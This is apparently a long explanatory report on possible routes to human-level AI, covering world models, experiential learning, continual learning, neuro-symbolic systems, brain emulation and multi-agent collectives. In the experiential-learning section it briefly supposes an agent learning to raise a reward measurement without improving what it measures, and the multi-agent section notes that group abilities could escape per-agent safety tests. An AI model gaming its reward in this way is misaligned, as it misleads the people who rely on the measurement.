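LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA training target but found current models brittle. LeCun still calls language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). The JEPA results on robots and video make a fair case for the method in those fields, but they are not evidence that it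 would outperform language models at what those models already do well.

### Learning from experience

Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton propose a different remedy in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents that learn mainly from the results of their actions, continuously over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. The reward would come from measurable effects, so a health agent might learn from a person's sleep and heart rate. Today a human rater often judges the advice before anyone has tried it, so training can't reward a good idea that the rater doesn't recognise.

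An agent learning from a long stream of experience cannot wait years for the final outcome before it learns. Sutton's *temporal-difference learning* lets it learn from changes in its own forecasts. Suppose a driver expects a 30-minute journey, but after ten minutes expects another 35. The forecast for the whole journey is now 45 minutes, so the driver can correct the first estimate by 15 minutes before arriving.

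Silver and Sutton's main evidence outside games is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. It started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated some 100 million more through trial and error. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver has since left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company built around this approach.

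Games and formal proofs have exact rules, and an agent can make many attempts quickly. In ordinary life attempts are slow, and an agent rewarded for raising a measurement may learn to do so without improving what the measurement stands for. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could adjust which measurements count. Human judgement would then correct the rewards without being the source of every one.

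### Continual learning and forgetting

Both proposals need *continual learning*, in which a system keeps learning after deployment and retains what it learns beyond a single conversation or task. A typical language model's weights stay fixed once it is in use. It can read notes from earlier sessions, but reading about a skill is often a poor substitute for practising it.

If a developer simply keeps training a network on new skills, it tends to lose old ones, because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose skill A works best when a certain weight is 2, and skill B works best when it is 5. Training on B alone moves the weight to 5 and damages A. *Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, adds a penalty for moving weights that matter to A. Training would then minimise (w − 5)² + c(w − 2)², where c measures how much A depends on the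 weight. If c is 3, the weight settles at 2.75, near the best value for A. If c is 0.1, it settles at about 4.73, near the best value for B. The method let one network learn several Atari games in turn, though it scored below separate networks that each learned a single game.

Other methods mix old examples into the new training, or store new skills in extra weights. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that models forgot less when they learned a new task by reinforcement learning than by imitating examples, because reinforcement learning changed their behaviour less overall. According to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), LeCun and colleagues at New York University have built a world model that corrects itself while planning, for instance when an object turns out lighter than expected. None of these methods has yet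 produced an AI employee that gets steadily better at its job over a year. Such a system would be harder to check for safety, because it would keep changing after it passed the tests.

### Neural networks with symbolic reasoning

*Neuro-symbolic* systems combine a neural network, which is good at guessing, with a program that follows exact rules. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), the rule-based part derives everything that follows from a diagram. If that doesn't yield the proof, a language model suggests a new point or line, and the rule-based part tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier program solved 10. AlphaProof is also a hybrid, because the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each step the network proposes.

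François Chollet, a long-standing critic of pure scaling, co-founded the company Ndea in 2025 to combine neural networks with a search for short programs. In robotics, *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) combines a JEPA with explicit rules for checking whether the robot has reached each sub-goal. Language models that write and run code are already hybrids in a sense, so hybrid systems may arrive without any break from the present approach. Hybrids work best where people have already defined the symbols. Lean can check a proof because every term in it has an exact meaning, but a goal such as "a tidy kitchen" has no such definition.

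### The abstraction barrier

Human symbols may limit language models too. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the *abstraction barrier* and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with scientific content only from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model, lacking calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. People extracted those concepts from the world over centuries, and current models inherit them ready-made. If the barrier is real, a system has to form new concepts from raw observations and test them by experiment, which takes time however fast the computer is.

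Lerchner's own paper on consciousness, *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), argues that physical processes count as symbols only because an experiencing being has divided them into meaningful states. Even if that is right, an unconscious machine might still find useful new categories. Fu and colleagues could recover physical quantities from embeddings that their model had learned from video and recorded actions. But they knew which quantities to look for, and they could not have searched this way for a concept that nobody had yet thought of.

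Zahavy (2026) makes a more detailed case in *LLMs can't jump*. When Einstein began work on general relativity, Newton's laws fitted almost every observation. The known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet. A new theory of space and time would therefore have done little for a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors. Einstein started instead from a thought experiment in which acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy concedes that a language model might derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, and proposes world models as a way to reach those assumptions. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) extends the argument to Max Planck, who did face a large conflict between theory and data. His solution, that energy comes in discrete amounts, did not fit within classical physics.

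Researchers have begun to run the thought experiment. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Given a few example programs in Python, a language invented decades later, the model could write some one-line programs. Given an encoder, it once produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is real generalisation, but it falls far short of discovering new physics. The model is also small, and some later information, such as the existence of the United Nations, leaked into its training text.

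Asking a modern model to rediscover old science is a worse test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-weight model could pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did for Lorentz's equations. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names, but 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced them. *The Einstein Test* proposes a stricter procedure in which a committee secretly chooses a past breakthrough and the AI gets only knowledge from before that breakthrough.

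Another way to rule out recall is to test AI on invented science. The British research agency ARIA built five simulated worlds with laws unlike Earth's and let AI agents experiment in them. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports a sharp rise in success over the preceding six months, with large differences between models and between worlds. The agents worked through simulated instruments, so someone had already decided what they could measure.

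Ding and Wang accept the barrier and argue that only interaction can show whether a new concept matches anything real. They favour testing concepts in commerce, because a payment either clears or doesn't. Both work at Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces. Whether a payment clears is a good check on a prediction, but payments are a poor source of new concepts because people have already defined what a payment is.

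### Evidence from mathematics

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence against a strong form of the barrier, which holds that models can only rearrange what people have written. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

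The Jacobian conjecture was that a map built from polynomials always has a polynomial inverse if it changes volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) preserves area, and another polynomial map, (x − y², y), undoes it. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had refuted the conjecture in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that people can verify the counterexample very quickly, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

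In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The claim is that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

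These systems came up with mathematical constructions, so invention within mathematics is no longer limited to humans. Zahavy could classify all three as deduction, which the argument accepts that language models can do, but logic only confirms that a construction works, and someone or something has to come up with it first.

Forming concepts from raw data is a different task from solving these three problems, which mathematicians had already posed, along with what would count as an answer. The models had also presumably read the modern literature. Newton's predecessors had no list of open conjectures about force, so they had to notice that force was worth defining and then test the concept against observation. More direct evidence of this ability would be an AI system that inferred a law from unprocessed sensor readings in terms nobody had given it, or introduced a definition that scientists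 adopted because it made many other problems easier.

### The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

If one mathematical argument is right, none of the learning systems above can reach human-level AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made it in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. In outline it runs:

1. Human behaviour is a collection of situations, each with the responses that a person might give.
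2. An engineer may draw as many error-free examples from it as time allows, and must find a program of limited size that responds in a human-like way.
3. The program only has to beat random guessing by a meaningful margin.
4. Suppose some practical method always finds such a program when one exists. "Practical" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
5. That method could then settle another question: whether some small program fits a set of data perfectly, or no small program does better than chance. The engineer would run the method and test its output on fresh examples.
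6. This second question is NP-hard, by a 2022 theorem of Shuichi Hirahara. A practical method would therefore solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which almost all specialists think impossible.

The authors conclude that no such method exists, however good the data.

Michael Guerzhoy's published reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), disputes the link between the first step and the fifth. Hirahara's theorem covers all kinds of data, including data contrived to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is only one kind, and the proof gives no reason to think it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in biases of actual learning systems, which make some patterns much easier for them to find.

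This reply seems to refute the claim that the theorem limits AI. The same reasoning would imply that no program can learn to predict human text better than chance, but language models do. A defender of the claim can still point out that nobody has described the structure that makes human behaviour learnable, so there is no proof that learning will succeed either.

### Why paradigm shifts are hard to forecast

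Genewein and colleagues think true paradigm shifts are close to impossible to predict. A forecaster would have to do much of the work of discovering the missing idea just to describe it in enough detail to estimate when it will arrive. Forecasters also can't plot progress toward a new idea on a graph, because it has no partial version to measure.

Counting past shifts is of limited help in predicting the next one. If shifts arrive at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 39%. If they arrive every five years on average, it is 63%. Which rate is right depends on whether the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the move to long reasoning count as shifts or as improvements. The count also includes only ideas that worked, and the next shift may not lead towards human-level AI.

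The timing also depends on the other routes. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to look harder for new paradigms if scaling reaches a limit, so the idea may come sooner if the present approach fails. Most past gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes that add up, and enough of those could supply what critics say is missing without anyone being able to say exactly when it happened.

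## Copying the human brain

In whole brain emulation, one of the paths Bostrom listed in 2014, engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model and run the model on a computer. This would not require a new idea about intelligence, because the engineers would be copying a system that is already intelligent.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for copying the human brain, drawn up after a workshop of specialists in Oxford. Its main hypothesis is that engineers need only a full inventory of the brain's parts and connections, plus rules for how each part responds to its neighbours from one moment to the next. If the inventory and rules are right, the model will think as the original did, even if no one can explain how. The engineers would still need some theory to know which parts matter and to tell whether the copy works.

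An *emulation* in this sense reproduces the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

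### Scanning, translating and running

The first step is to scan the brain, which destroys it. After death, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image every slice with an electron microscope. They need this much detail because the narrowest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.

Scanning a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres at a resolution of 10 nanometres in each direction means recording 5 × 10¹⁷ points. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one of the fastest electron microscopes, which scans with 91 beams at once, records up to 200 million points a second over long periods. Twenty of these microscopes, running non-stop, would need about four years to scan the mouse brain. A human brain is roughly 2,400 times larger, so scanning one in the same time would take about 48,000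 microscopes.

At two bytes per point, the mouse images fill about one exabyte, or a million terabytes. The human images would fill about 2,400 exabytes, or about 15% of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025. Compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming the later steps, which would reduce the human images to about 19 exabytes.

In the second step, software aligns the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the *synapses*, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. With slices 20 nanometres thick, a fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images. If the software had a one in 50,000 chance of losing the fibre at each image, it would follow the whole fibre only 37% of the time. People therefore have to check the tracing, and this checking has been the most expensive part of the work. The software must also estimate how strongly each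 synapse acts and how each neuron responds.

The third step is to run the model. In one of the simplest models of a neuron, *leaky integrate-and-fire*, incoming signals build up a charge that steadily leaks away, and the neuron fires when the charge reaches a threshold. Suppose each signal adds 3 units, half the charge leaks away between signals, and the threshold is 5. The charge reaches 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, so the neuron fires on the third signal. If signals arrive half as often, three quarters of the charge leaks away between them, so the charge never rises above 4 and the neuron does not fire.

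Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons would require about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single high-end AI chip can calculate that fast, but it holds less than 0.3 terabytes. For large brains, memory and the traffic between chips limit emulation more than arithmetic does. The emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, which would add comparatively little computation.

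### How much detail is enough

The roadmap ranks possible emulations by how much of the brain's physics and chemistry they include. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain running at normal speed. The last column shows when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. The earlier date follows the trend for supercomputers, and the later one the trend for ordinary computers.

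| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of many chemicals | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
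| 10 | Also the position of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

Level 6 requires ten million times as much computation as level 4. If computation per dollar grows by 50% a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, making up the difference will take 40 years. The earliest date in the table has already proved far too optimistic. Frontier, the first supercomputer to sustain 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test, did so in 2022 and cost roughly $600 million.

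The level of detail an emulation needs depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*. A program can emulate an old computer without simulating the electrons in its chips, because only the ones and zeros affect the result. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, since small eddies keep altering large ones. If the brain resembles the computer at the scale of synapses, engineers can replace the chemistry inside each synapse with a short formula. If it resembles turbulence at every scale, emulation is infeasible. A part can't be ignored just because it is small, since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed.

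Most of the workshop's participants expected brain emulation to require a model between levels 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Researchers can test this by emulating a small animal at several levels and finding the coarsest emulation that still behaves correctly. They could also train an animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembers the training.

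### From the worm to the human

A *connectome* is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. Biologists published the first in 1986, for *C. elegans*, a one-millimetre worm with about 300 neurons. Nearly four decades later, nobody had emulated the worm. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical that attracts it.

Mapping the fruit fly brain is the largest success so far. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it. Another team released the connectome of a male's brain and nerve cord in 2025.

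Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, worked with colleagues to turn the FlyWire diagram into a simulation of more than 127,000 neurons. The neurons all followed the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule and differed only in their connections and in whether they excited or inhibited others. The team fitted a single number, the strength per synapse, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a motor neuron for feeding fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then stimulated other sensors in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and antenna-cleaning were right.

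Antenna-cleaning is the fairer test, since the team had tuned the model on feeding. The model was crude but still did this well, which suggests that wiring explains much of a simple reflex. But its neurons were silent until someone stimulated them, and it left out direct electrical links between neurons and most of the slower chemical signals that change how circuits behave. It also had no body. In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues built a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically. Its controller is an ordinary neural network that learned from recorded movements and rewards, so its skill isn't evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

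Mapping a whole mammal brain is much further off. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracing of outgoing fibres for about 1,700 of those neurons. Projects under way aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest mapped human sample, removed during epilepsy surgery, is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. It contains some 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them when the map was first released.

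Some simulations have as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues ran one with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated its connections from medical scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimetres wide, far too coarse to show a single neuron. The simulation tested the hardware and could match some large-scale patterns of brain activity, but it did not copy the connections between individual neurons in anyone's brain.

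### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The neuron in the earlier example fired because its threshold was 5. With the same connections but a threshold of 6, it would never have fired, since its charge approaches 6 without reaching it. An electron microscope shows where synapses are and how large they are, but not a neuron's threshold or leak. It also shows little about which chemicals a synapse releases or which receptors receive them.

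Some signals between neurons bypass the wiring. Randi and colleagues tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm by activating one neuron with light and watching the other. Signals often spread differently from predictions based on the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their synapses. Even between two worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ, and nobody knows how much of that variation matters.

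Recording a living brain supplies some of the missing information, but rarely enough on its own, because many combinations of thresholds and synapse strengths produce the same activity. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by switching individual neurons on or off and measuring the effect. This works in worms and flies, but in a mouse these methods reach little more than a millimetre deep because brain tissue scatters light. The best recordings cover about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once, and recordings in people cover hundreds at most.

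Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and apply the result to larger brains. Machine learning may help. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown values through training until the model could detect motion in film clips. Many of its simulated neurons then responded to the same features as the real ones. This method requires knowing a task that the circuit performs, which is easier to identify for a fly's visual system than for most of the human cortex.

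### What it would cost

A 2023 estimate put the cost of correcting a whole mouse connectome by hand at $1 billion or more. The cost is falling quickly. In 2025 an AI system called PATHFINDER sped up correction 84-fold on high-quality images. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost from $100 million up to the billion-dollar range.

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. Scaling up the 2023 estimate puts the cost of corrections at $1.2 trillion, or about $15 billion if an 84-fold gain in speed cuts the cost in proportion. The 48,000 microscopes would cost between $24 billion and $480 billion at present prices of $0.5 million to $10 million each, excluding running costs. These are crude extrapolations, and cheaper imaging could overturn them. One candidate for cheaper imaging is *expansion microscopy*, which swells the tissue in a gel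 until a light microscope can resolve its synapses.

Even the high cost estimate for microscopes is less than the four biggest technology spenders planned to invest in 2026, so money alone doesn't rule the project out. But a complete scan would be of limited use unless researchers knew how to turn it into working neurons, and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Which would come first

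Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough. That date rests mostly on trends in computing, and the slow progress with the worm suggests that the biology may take longer. Meanwhile, forecast dates for AI in general have moved earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends centre on the 2030s. The most recent large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

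Emulation is therefore unlikely to produce the first human-level AI. It is a stronger candidate if the other routes stall, because researchers can measure its progress and already know that the brains it copies work. AI may also bring emulation closer, as PATHFINDER has begun to do. A faithful emulation of a typical person would be human-level AI by definition. To exceed human level, its owners could run it faster than real time or make many copies.

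Some supporters prefer this route because they expect it to be safer. They argue that an emulation would inherit the motives and moral sense of the person scanned, so nobody would have to specify human values in code. This would require a very accurate copy. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it easier to make an emulation that learns and behaves like a human in general than one that preserves a particular individual, so early emulations might be capable but differ from the person scanned. Even an accurate copy could be unsafe, because people sometimes have bad motives and an owner could edit the copy.

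In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warned that emulation research would reveal how parts of the brain work long before anyone could copy a whole one, and that engineers could build those parts into AI without human values. Lappalainen's model, which combines fly wiring with machine learning, shows that such mixtures are possible, though it only detects motion, which is far simpler than what a mind does. If Bostrom is right, funding emulation to make AI safer could speed up the kind of AI that emulation's supporters hoped to avoid.

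### Improving people instead

Biological enhancement would start from living people. Bostrom calculated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos could raise IQ by at most about 11.5 points, given good enough genetic prediction. The children would need about two decades to grow up, and each further round of selection would ordinarily take another generation. Surgery or gene editing in adults would have to improve a mature brain without damaging it, and every step would need long medical trials.

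Brain-computer interfaces can restore abilities that people have lost. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and lets people with paralysis move a cursor at up to 8 bits a second. This helps people who cannot use their hands, but a healthy person gains little. Faster links would not necessarily make people much cleverer, because, as Bostrom points out, the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and the hard part is making sense of them.

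## Combining many AI systems

The fourth route applies Bostrom's point about organisations to AI. A group of systems would have superhuman ability even if no single system in it did. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly critique of an essay in *Science* by James Evans and colleagues, describes the argument that AI agents should be able to solve problems together that none could solve alone, because people can. The analogy is weak because members of a human group know different things, whereas ten thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge.

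### Comprehensive AI Services

Writers on superintelligence had usually imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS) instead, a large and growing collection of AI systems that each perform particular tasks. His slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), give the argument in a few steps:

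1. AI systems perform tasks, and they come from research and development.
2. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so engineers can automate it piece by piece.
3. Automated development improves the tools of development, which speeds up the next round.
4. In the end the collection can supply a service for any task people do, and for others besides.

Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan, and no existing AI service can do it. One service collects labelled examples, another trains a model on them, and a third tests the model, which then becomes a new service. None of the three needs general intelligence or a goal that outlasts the job. In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), the generality expected of AGI comes from the whole collection of services, which can always produce one it lacks. In a talk transcribed in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence*,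 he added that a base of technology is not itself an agent. Customers could still order agents, but progress wouldn't depend on having one at the centre.

### Patchworks, markets and group agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to agents. Its *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that general ability may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of human level but have complementary skills and access. One agent might be good at reading contracts, another might have permission to use a company's accounts, and a third might write software. Together they could do the work of a finance department. A safety team that tested each agent separately would miss this ability.

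A market is one possible way for agents from different companies to divide work. An agent with a document to translate could invite bids, compare prices and past ratings, and hire the best bidder, which might then hire a specialist to check the legal terms. No single agent or person would have to plan the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues suggest running such markets as "sandbox economies", partly or wholly closed off from the human economy, with auditable records and reputations that agents can lose.

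Genewein and colleagues also expect some collections of agents to become *group agents*, a term from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for organisations with beliefs and aims of their own. A group's view can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three agents run a company that launches a product only if it is both safe and profitable. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but unsafe. If they vote on each question separately, two of them vote that it is safe and two vote that it is profitable, so the company launches a product that two of the three would have held back.

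Such a company could also be structured very differently from a human one. If each manager can deal with eight people, a chief executive needs five layers of staff to reach about 33,000 people. An AI chief executive could in principle talk to all of them directly, and Genewein and colleagues think this would remove much of the delay and distortion that bureaucracy causes.

### Where the gains come from

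The simplest benefit of using many agents is speed. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Claude Research, an Anthropic tool that cut the time for complex questions by up to 90% by running many searches at once. Splitting the work also lets each agent read only what it needs, which helps because models can get confused when they have to keep track of a lot of similar material, such as several overlapping versions of a program.

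Specialisation could add more. A company could train one copy of a model on many lifetimes' worth of recorded experience in, say, tax law, run thousands of copies of that specialist in the busy season, and switch them off afterwards. A discovery by one copy could reach all the others at once. But most "specialists" today are the same general model with different instructions, so Genewein and colleagues think current groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from a real division of labour. They consider it an open question whether groups of near-identical models can gain much more than that.

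### Amdahl's law and other losses

Some steps have to wait for others. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out what this does to parallel computing, and Electric's *Amdahl's Law for AI Agents* (2026) applies his formula to agents. If a fraction S of a job must be done in order and N agents share the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / (S + (1 − S)/N)

Take a job that would occupy one agent for 100 hours, ten of which consist of steps that must follow one another.

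| Agents | Hours in order | Hours on the shared part | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00009 | 10.00009 | just under 10 |

Suppose a job includes work that would take one AI agent about 90 hours but can be shared among many, plus ten hours of steps that must be done in order. A million agents would finish the shared work in a third of a second, but the ordered steps would still take ten hours. Going from 100 agents to a million would save less than an hour, while halving the time for the ordered steps would save five. This limit applies to the speed of a fixed job, so it doesn't by itself limit how hard a problem the group can solve.

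Amdahl's formula also leaves out the work of coordination. Four agents form six pairs that may need to exchange information, eight form 28, and a hundred form 4,950. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* (Khailo, 2026) reports that one programmer with about four agents adds about 70,000 lines of code a month, up from 14,000 by hand. Khailo estimates that eight agents would reduce this to 67,000. This is one person's record, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but it shows how adding agents can start to lower a team's output while the team is still small.

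Research agents working in parallel can also duplicate each other's work, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. A second car factory doubles output, but a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. If 100 agents each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, they will cover only about 63 of them. If they are copies of one model and all prefer the same ten, they will cover ten at most. A shared list of who is trying what would prevent this, but would require some communication.

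Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If five copies made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five get the same questions wrong, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, and the unanimous answer looks more trustworthy than it is.

### Experiments with teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured these gains and losses across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that talked to each other, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. The tasks ranged from financial analysis to planning in a game. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computation.

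The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, which splits neatly into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, equivalent to a score rising from 35% to 63%. On web browsing, the best teams scored 9.2% higher. On planning, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator reviewed their output.

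Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. That threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in scores. The design also puts teams at a disadvantage, since their members share a budget that a single agent has to itself. The experiment therefore compares teams and single agents on the same total budget, and doesn't show what a company with spare chips would gain by adding agents that each have a full budget.

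Park, Kontonis and colleagues ran that experiment in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), using ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The agents were identical copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no assigned roles. Each had to claim a different approach, post its findings to a shared log, and adopt another agent's method only if it was clearly getting better results. The researchers ran 64 solo attempts at each of 25 games, and 20 attempts by teams of each size.

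| Agents | At least one succeeds, working alone | Team succeeds | Solo agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The averages are low because Sonnet 4.6 could not finish most of the games in any arrangement. On one game it could finish, a solo agent succeeded 9.4% of the time. Three independent tries would produce at least one success about 26% of the time, but teams of three succeeded 90% of the time. Once an agent solved a level, the others could start from there.

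Communication made teams use nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of solo agents, and with small token budgets the solo agents did better. But to match the teams' performance, solo agents would have needed four to five times as many tokens as the teams used.

The gains carried over to some research tasks. In 96 hours, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol built a program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy and fits into 1,957 bytes. The best human version takes 2,461 bytes, and the best by a single agent takes 3,160. On a test of command-line work, however, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reliable way to tell which partial solution is better. Without one, agents may drop a good approach for a worse one. This would also explain why, in earlier studies, groups of models that debated an answer did no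 better than one model working alone.

### Can a million agents create superintelligence?

The futurist and investor Ramez Naam doubts that combining many AI agents would produce superintelligence. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that extra agents mainly add speed. They finish many problems sooner, but their ability to solve harder ones grows very slowly with their number and may stop growing altogether. Naam compares the measured gains with those that forecasters assume when they predict an intelligence explosion. The measured gains are far smaller at 100 agents, and orders of magnitude smaller when he extrapolates to a billion. He concedes that the data are thin and expects to revise his conclusion as more arrive.

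The best evidence against him comes from another of the puzzle games. No solo agent finished it in 64 attempts, but teams of five finished it 65% of the time. Bad luck in the solo attempts can't explain the difference, because even if a solo agent's true chance were 5%, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 23% of the time. So a group can solve problems that its members practically never solve alone, at least when it can recognise progress.

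Much of Naam's argument still holds despite that result. The largest team had five agents, and Park and colleagues say returns may diminish beyond that. GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on the same games, so a better model also achieved more than a bigger team.

The most striking case of using many agents is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2026 the company produced a proof that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single problem, and Naam's editor, the economist Noah Smith, notes that people widely credit the proof to a large swarm. The case shows that a swarm can take part in a major discovery, but not how much the swarm's size contributed, because there is no comparison with 100 agents or with one agent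 that ran for longer.

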